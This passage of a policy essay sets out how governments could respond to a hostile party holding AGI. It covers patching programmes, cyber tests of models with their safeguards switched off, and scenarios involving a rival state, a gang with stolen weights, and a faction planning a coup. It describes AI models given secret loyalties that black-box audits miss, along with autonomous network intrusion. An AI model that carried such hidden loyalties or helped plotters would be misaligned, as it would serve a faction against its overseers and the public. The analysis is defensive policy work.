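So even at the average speed, users had the full 45 days before Fable's release only if the maintainer received the report within four days of the launch. If the maintainer needed all 90 days, the secrecy period would end almost four weeks after the release. The 150 organisations that Anthropic added on 2 June had at most one week before the release.

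These figures don't show exactly when attackers caught up. Fable's safeguards should have delayed them, and a US government order took the model offline for more than two weeks in June. But OpenAI was close behind. Around the start of May, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos, to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

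Criminals may have had to wait longer for a model they could run without any supervision. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview between early August and early November. The institute warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

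Attacks have started to increase. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched over a thousand flaws in a month, and that officials hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were using cheap open-weight models, among other tools, to exploit known weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The immediate problem is therefore organisations that neglect basic repairs, and finding thousands more flaws won't help them unless somebody installs the patches.

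Defenders may also be slower to use AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that an NCSC official made this argument in September. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's computer, but a hospital that lets an agent change its live systems could lose access to patient records.

Selective access can still work after a hostile party has AGI, but it no longer provides a head start. The rival in the scenario had used its system for six weeks before ministers heard about it. Ministers should immediately give grid operators the home laboratory's best model to find and fix flaws, starting with equipment connected to the internet, and should assume that the rival already knows some of those flaws. Some control equipment can be patched only when the operator shuts it down. Until then, engineers can disconnect it from outside networks.

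### Two models against a hardened network

On 1 December the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a test of whether models could break into a much better protected network. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated company network. Security specialists helped build it over five months, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no route deliberately left for an attacker to find.

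GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models wrote or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

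The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching. The test therefore does not show whether defenders would have noticed the intrusion in time to stop it, or whether the models would still have succeeded if they had needed to stay hidden. Staying hidden would probably take longer and cost more.

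A simple example shows how much a security team could matter. Suppose an attack takes 40 steps that someone could notice, and the team independently has a 5% chance of noticing each one. The attacker finishes unseen with probability

0.95^40 ≈ 13%

That is a large improvement on a network where every attack succeeds. But at $168 an attempt, an attacker targeting similar companies would spend only about $1,300 per undetected success. The team also has to act quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so responding to an alert the next morning could be too late.

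Real products are still harder for these models than the result might suggest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none in the most difficult group. When the Zero Energy results came out, the NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Installing patches that quickly would close the gap between a patch's release and its installation, but it would not shorten the two weeks that maintainers typically need to write one.

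### Preparing for attacks that succeed

Because some attacks will get through, defenders also need ways to limit the damage and recover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on raw capability. Glasswing's backlog supports this view, since the models found flaws far faster than organisations could respond. But slow adoption is less reassuring when the attacker is a small group with few procedures to change.

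In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of Ukraine's power companies. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. A company that has removed its manual controls, or no longer employs people who can use them, would depend more on its software having no flaws. Governments can pay to keep manual controls in place and to run regular drills. These preparations work against an AGI even if nobody knows which flaw it will exploit.

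Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one useful defence against biological attacks. Manufacturers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. They had warned the software's suppliers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Warning the suppliers first was selective access on a small scale, and here too protection depended on defenders installing a repair.

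Even with a 3% failure rate, an attacker who ordered 20 different versions would have about a 46% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.97^20), assuming each order's outcome was independent. Companies could reduce that risk by sharing warnings about suspicious customers, since most of the other orders would raise an alarm. Screening also needs to cover every supplier, including makers of machines that let laboratories produce DNA themselves.

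If a pathogen escapes anyway, faster vaccines can save many lives. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, compared with 326 days for the first Covid-19 vaccine. Suppose masks, air filters and isolation slow an outbreak so that cases double every 20 days. Cases would grow 32-fold in 100 days and about 80,000-fold in 326 days, if that rate continued and enough people remained to infect. If cases doubled every five days, they would grow a million-fold in 100 days. Fast vaccine development therefore needs to be combined with protection that slows the disease from the start.

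AGI could help most before an outbreak, by designing prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses and planning trials. Factories and trial volunteers would still have to be ready.

### Sharing with allied governments

A government can help its allies at several levels. It can send them patches and warnings, let them use a model hosted on its own computers, invite them to test a model before release, or give them the weights. Current cooperation is mostly at the lower levels. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and its agreements with Australia and Germany cover research and evaluation, not ownership of a model. Britain is also trying out commercial frontier models in its own cyber defence, as *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes.

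Allies can lose such access suddenly. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials worried about a way round Fable's safeguards, but the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's account, and the government's letter gave no details.

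More than 100 American companies and agencies got Mythos back about a week before access resumed worldwide on 30 June (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An ally that had moved its security work to Mythos 5 would have had to wait until then. Responders to a hostile party's AGI should agree in advance what would make them suspend an ally's access and how much notice they would give. They should also exempt allied staff who are already repairing critical systems from any suspension.

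The United States has restricted help to a close ally before. British scientists had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, but in 1946 Congress largely ended the exchange of atomic information. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. The two governments resumed close cooperation in 1958, and the United States shared weapon designs that Britain could use for its own arsenal. Other NATO members accepted American nuclear bombs on their territory for protection, but the bombs stayed in American custody and the host countries couldn't use them without American permission.

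Proposals for AI include both kinds of arrangement. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested in 2025 that a joint AGI project could copy Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and partner countries founded in 1964, in which members held shares. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, proposed in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023 that a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries should develop defences against dangerous AI. If one laboratory lost control of its system or was captured by a hostile government, the others could respond. Bengio's network would better withstand a single coup or air strike, but it would cost more, and the weights could leak from more sites.

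Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for a coalition of democracies that would secure an AI advantage and offer to share the benefits with countries that joined. Such a coalition would exclude hostile governments and perhaps neutral ones. Even if it is reasonable to deny neutral countries the model, withholding security patches from them would leave vulnerable computers that attackers could use against everyone.

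Sharing patches can weaken the responders' own spying. A public fix to a widely used program also protects the rival's computers, so it may remove a flaw that the responders were using to watch the rival's laboratory. Keeping the flaw secret is also dangerous, because knowledge of it can leak. The WannaCry worm used a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. When the rival is already using AGI to search the same software, responders should usually publish the fix, because they can't expect to remain the only ones who know about the flaw.

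### Signs that a programme is failing

Officials need to measure protection, because a program can find many flaws and still leave hardly anyone safer. The table lists signs of protection that outsiders can check, with Glasswing's record on each.

| Sign | Glasswing's record in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reports arrive faster than maintainers can patch | About 150 a week against 23, from May to November |
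| Maintainers stop responding | They had acknowledged 91% of reports by May and 71% by November |
| Essential services join too late | Many joined at most a week before Fable's general release |
| Other developers catch up before defenders finish | GPT-5.5 completed one of the UK's simulated attacks within about a month of the launch |
| Totals don't agree | The summary claimed 421 patches and the ledger showed 202 |
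| Users don't install patches | The dashboard doesn't measure installation |

The fall in acknowledgements is worrying, though Anthropic's removal of duplicate reports makes the two percentages hard to compare exactly. Maintainers who have stopped answering won't benefit from a more capable model, and sending them more reports could make the serious ones harder to find. Such a programme should pause lower-priority reports and pay people to clear the serious ones first.

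Some failures would be less visible. A recipient's employee might use the model to break into a competitor's systems, or a government might give access to politically favoured companies while water suppliers waited. Independent auditors should therefore be able to inspect usage records and the reasons for choosing each recipient. They should also visit a sample of hospitals and power companies to check whether the patches are running on their machines.

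## Choosing a response: three worked scenarios

Installed patches help against any hostile party. Most other responses work against only some parties, so the scenarios below differ mainly in who has the AGI: a nuclear-armed state, a criminal group, or a faction inside a government or company.

### A nuclear-armed state six months ahead

Suppose a nuclear-armed state has AGI and the best laboratory in the responding countries is six months behind. The responders also have nuclear weapons. Their intelligence agencies are confident that the rival government directs the system, but they have found no malicious code in anyone's power grid and no sign that the rival can find submarines.

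In the first week, the responders should give grid operators and hospitals selective access to the home laboratory's best model. They should also check their nuclear command links, but quietly, because a public alert could look like preparation for a first strike. Meanwhile, an envoy can privately tell the rival what the responders know, name two or three acts they would treat as an attack, and offer continued chip sales if both sides let inspectors watch their next training runs.

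At this stage, a full chip ban is more useful as a threat than as an immediate measure. It would cut a rival's share of world computing only from 20% to about 13% in six months, and responders who impose it on the first day have much less to offer in negotiations.

Spies should also start work that week. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. It also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state has to find valuable tasks that the system can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes there may not be any. Responders can therefore watch for new weapons and factories, and start on countermeasures such as decoy missile launchers before the weapons are ready. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy also includes developing ways to counter an adversary's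 AI-enabled forces.

Ministers should hold back sabotage, missile strikes and public ultimatums. An ultimatum would make it humiliating for the rival to comply and embarrassing for the responders to wait. Ministers should also decide now what evidence would change their minds, because people who think time is short tend to want drastic action. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in another RAND crisis exercise, participants who believed that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those procedures include the reviews that might catch a false report.

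The responders should wait no more than six weeks for an answer. If the rival has refused inspectors by then and is buying chips through front companies, the offer has failed and the responders should impose the ban. If the rival starts finding hidden submarines, its lead may be becoming decisive, and the case for sabotaging its next system becomes much stronger. A deadly attack on the grid would strengthen the legal case for force. If the rival loses control of the AGI, the responders should offer help instead of making threats. If successive tests show the gap shrinking, they can do less.

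### When a strike would be worth the risk

A rough calculation shows what ministers would have to believe before ordering an attack on the rival's data centres. Suppose that if they wait, there is a 15% chance that the rival comes to dominate them. A strike halves that chance to 7.5% but adds a 10% chance of a major war. If *D* is the harm from domination and *W* the harm from war, then

expected harm from waiting = 0.15 × *D*

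expected harm from striking = 0.075 × *D* + 0.10 × *W*

Striking does less expected harm only if

0.10 × *W* < 0.075 × *D*, which means *W* < 0.75 × *D*

So the strike is justified only if war is less than 0.75 times as bad as domination. Someone who thinks the two would be equally bad should reject it.

That assumes the rival certainly has AGI. Suppose the chance is only 30%, which is where one fairly good warning left ministers in the earlier false-alarm example. The strike then does some good in only 30% of cases, but the 10% risk of war remains, because the missiles land on the rival's territory whatever is in the buildings:

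0.10 × *W* < 0.30 × 0.075 × *D*, which means *W* < 0.225 × *D*

The threshold drops to about 0.23. Domination would now have to be more than four times as bad as war.

Holding the chance of war fixed is a large simplification. A rival without AGI might be less able to retaliate, or angrier because the accusation was false. The calculation also adds war and domination together as separate harms, though a country could lose a war and then be dominated by the winner. It leaves out the people the strike would kill, the damage to international law, and the possibility that the rival publishes the weights in revenge. The assumption that a strike halves the risk may also be too optimistic, since past strikes on nuclear programmes delayed them without ending them.

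Some changes to the assumptions lower the threshold substantially. If the rival moves to other data centres and the responders need two strikes to halve the risk, each with an independent 10% chance of war, the total chance of war is 19% and the threshold falls from 0.75 to about 0.39. The responders could also try inspections and better defences instead of waiting or striking. If these cut the chance of domination to 10%, a single strike would remove only another 2.5 percentage points, and the threshold would be 0.25.

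The calculation should also include the chance that the AGI holder attacks first, which strengthens the case for a strike. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, points out that states may be tempted to go to war to secure the advantages of AGI as well as to deny them to a rival. If waiting carries a 4% chance of war and striking a 10% chance, the strike adds only 6 percentage points, and the threshold rises to 1.25.

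The hardest number to settle is how bad domination would be compared with war. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions within days. Domination might mean tribute and lost territory, or a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Only someone who expects something close to permanent tyranny could easily accept a threshold of 0.23, and that person should also be nearly certain that the rival could impose it.

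RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. In this calculation, doubt about whether the rival has AGI always weakens the case for a strike. With numbers close to these, a responder that still has peaceful options shouldn't attack.

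### A criminal group with a stolen model

Now suppose a gang has stolen an AGI's weights from a company and is running them on rented servers to break into banks and hospitals. The company still has the original, so the gang has no monopoly on AGI. It also has no army or nuclear weapons, but it moves quickly. CyberScoop reported in September 2026 that hackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters had used AI agents to go from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another breach, which exposed access tokens for more than 40 organisations, took about 34 hours.

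*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) gives governments questions to consider about measures ranging from private-sector engagement, law enforcement and finance to military action. Against this gang, governments would rely mainly on cloud companies, police and banks.

In the first hours, the company should tell the government exactly which model it has lost and give cloud providers ways to recognise the file. Providers can then look for accounts that have recently started to run large AI models around the clock. Before closing an account, they should save its logs and, where the law allows, a copy of each machine's memory, since these may help police find the gang's members. Where possible, providers should close all known accounts at the same time.

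Providers probably won't find every account. If the gang has eight and providers independently have an 80% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 0.8^8, or about 17%. The speed of detection also matters. Suppose the gang needs 12 hours to set the model up somewhere new. If providers take 48 hours to find each new account, the model runs for 48 hours out of every 60, or 80% of the time. If they take six hours, it runs for six hours out of every 18, or a third of the time. A gang that can work for only six hours at a stretch would struggle to finish a 34-hour operation, but it could still finish a three-hour one, so the victims' own defences have to stop the short attacks.

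A quick search is harder in the United States because cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers or share customer information with the government (CNAS, 2026). A rich gang could also buy a suitable server for a few hundred thousand dollars, or hijack someone else's.

Arrests matter because a gang that loses its servers can rent more. In February 2024, police from several countries seized 34 servers belonging to LockBit, then the most active ransomware group, and arrested two people. The group was back online within a week. Police later named its alleged leader and froze more of its money, and the National Crime Agency said LockBit's attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. A gang with AGI might recover faster, but its members would still have to spend their money somewhere and trust one another.

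The company should also give defenders early access to the stolen model, since the thieves already have it. Governments should not release the model to the public, order a general shutdown of cloud services that hospitals need, or bomb a data centre because one of its customers is a criminal. Sanctions on the country where the gang lives make sense only if its government refuses to help. If that government is protecting the gang or using the gang to carry out attacks, responders are facing a hostile state.

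Two other discoveries would change the plan. One is evidence that the gang is buying laboratory equipment or synthetic DNA. Police should then arrest everyone they can find, even if they lose the chance to trace the others, and immediately warn DNA suppliers and health agencies. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the results (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI is probably infeasible, and participants prioritized medical countermeasures and threat detection.

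The other is that the gang has published the weights. Any other criminal could then run the model, so closing the gang's accounts would protect few people, and governments should move most of their effort to repairs and backups.

Officials can tell the response is failing if attacks using the same tools resume within days of a shutdown, if stolen data keeps appearing for sale, or if people with no connection to the gang are found to have the model. A drop in rented accounts could mislead them, because the gang may have moved to its own hardware.

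A government can prepare most of this in advance. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked incident-response plans as the third most cost-effective way to improve AI security, and Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills and agreed triggers for activating such plans. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes rehearsals in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where senior officials had to respond to criminals exploiting a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT. Somebody has to have the authority to close the gang's account, even if a provider finds it at two in the morning.

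### A faction with sole access

The last holder is a small group inside a government or company that has taken exclusive control of an AGI. In April 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how such a group could seize a country. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies, and that even established democracies are at risk.

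They describe three ways advanced AI makes a coup easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties, and because AI helps build later AI, those loyalties could pass into new systems that an army buys without knowing about them. Finally, a few people with exclusive access could set a huge number of expert-level AI workers to planning, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had weaker tools. The plotters might then take over military robots, build their own forces, or remove the checks on an elected leader one at a time.

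Until now, people who refuse to take part have been one of the main protections against coups. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Some officers ignored or delayed orders. Within about three hours, 190 members of parliament had got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn.

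Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each one independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. Real people watch what their colleagues do, so refusals aren't independent, but a smaller plot is still much easier to keep secret.

The safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose are meant to restore some of those refusals. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or with planting secret loyalties. They would audit the training data and code, build security strong enough to stop their own senior executives, and have outsiders test the models. They would disclose what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and share access with several independent bodies. Governments would make these measures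 compulsory, give legislators their own technical staff, and buy military AI from more than one supplier. They would also make sure that no one person could direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single centralised AI project unless one was needed to reduce other dangers.

Most of these safeguards have to be in place before a faction gets control. A rule built into a model won't stop plotters who have a version without it. Audits can also miss hidden loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that auditors who could only question models detected few planted loyalties, while checks of the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples.

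If domestic officials learn of the plot before the faction controls the police and courts, they should act within a day. A judge, a parliamentary committee or a company's board, depending on where the faction is based, can order engineers to suspend the plotters' accounts and secure the weights, training data and usage logs. From then on, two separate offices should have to approve each use of the system. Military commanders should confirm any unusual order in person with someone outside the suspected group. Officials should not publicly accuse the plotters before taking these steps, because the accusation might prompt them to use the system immediately.

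They also have to be careful about who takes over the AGI. If a president seizes it from a company to stop the executives and then keeps it for the presidency alone, the country has the same problem with the president that it had with the executives.

Foreign pressure works badly here. Sanctions take months, which is too slow to stop a coup that can happen in a night. They also hurt the people who might still resist. A foreign threat or an air strike would give the faction a reason to declare an emergency.

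Giving AGI to outsiders doesn't help much either. A neighbouring state with an equal system could protect its own networks, but it couldn't make the faction's soldiers obey a court. Giving AGI to a rival faction could start a civil war, and the winner might keep the system. Sharing access with the country's own courts, legislature and auditors helps more because they have legal authority to stop the plotters, though it works best before the crisis. Foreign governments can do more by quietly passing evidence to those institutions and protecting whistleblowers who escape.

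The clearest signs of failure are auditors losing access, gaps in the usage logs, and large amounts of computing that nobody will explain. Sudden dismissals of security staff would be another clear sign, especially if AI systems replaced them. Once the faction commands the police and the army, foreign responders have to treat it as a hostile state, possibly a nuclear-armed one. Resistance at home would then depend on whether the new rulers still needed people who could refuse to work for them.

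### The options compared

The entries below are judgements. Speed means the time until an option starts to have an effect.

| Option | Speed | Can responders undo it? | Effect once the holder has AGI | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private talks and inspections | Days to open, weeks or months to agree | Yes | Can limit harmful uses and the next system | The holder stalls while it builds |
| Repairs and selective access | Days for urgent repairs, months for the rest | Access yes; patches rarely need undoing | Still protects, but without a head start | Nobody installs the repairs |
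| Chip ban | Months to years | Yes, though lost customers may not return | Slows the next system, not the current one | The holder acts before its advantage fades |
| Cloud cut-off | Hours after finding the account | Yes | Stops rented copies until they move | Innocent customers lose services |
| Threat of sabotage | Days | Partly; retreat makes later threats weaker | May deter particular uses | The holder attacks first or calls a bluff |
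| Covert sabotage | Months to prepare | Seldom | Delays the next system | Discovery ends talks and brings retaliation |
| Armed attack | Weeks to prepare, hours to carry out | No | Cuts computing but rarely destroys every copy | Major war |
| Copying the weights | Unpredictable | No | Ends the monopoly | Backdoors, and more copies to leak |
| Lawful takeover | A day, after preparation | Yes, if courts stay independent | Works if officials find every copy | The new controller abuses the system |
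| Equal capability for allies | Weeks for hosted access, years for new weapons | Hosted access yes; weights no | Ends the monopoly and can strengthen defence | Misuse, accidents and theft |

### Steps that combine and steps that clash

Repairing networks works well with almost every other response because it limits how the AGI's holder can retaliate. Inspections pair well with a chip supply that is conditional on them, and a stolen copy of the AGI can help repair the networks.

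Reassurance and covert sabotage undercut each other. If a foreign minister promises to leave the rival's project alone while hackers are corrupting its training runs, discovery would make every later promise worthless. Suppose an inspection agreement is worth 30 to the responders and sabotage would buy a delay worth 10, but discovery would end the agreement. Sabotage then pays only if

10 > *p* × 30, which means *p* < 33%

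where *p* is the chance of discovery. A holder that can use AGI to search its own systems would probably exceed that. Sabotage might still be sensible after talks have failed, when there is no agreement left to lose.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to show why governments might choose sabotage anyway. In its simplest model, the United States and China interact only once. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, so both choose sabotage. Repeated dealings can change this, because a government that cheats may lose the benefits of later cooperation. That incentive to cooperate weakens if either side expects the next AI system to settle the contest for good. Responders who want an agreement to last should therefore avoid telling a rival, or themselves, that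 the next few months will decide everything.

Other conflicts are mostly about timing. Closing a gang's cloud account stops an attack but tells the gang that police have found it, so investigators may want to watch for another hour while the bank under attack wants the account closed now. Equipping ten allies with AGI protects them from blackmail, but the rival may see them as a hostile alliance racing to overtake it, so the offer of mutual limits should go to the rival before the allies get their systems.

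Different ministries would run these operations, often in secret from one another. Spies might be days from copying the weights when the air force asks to bomb the building that holds them. Somebody senior has to know about every operation and be able to stop any of them.
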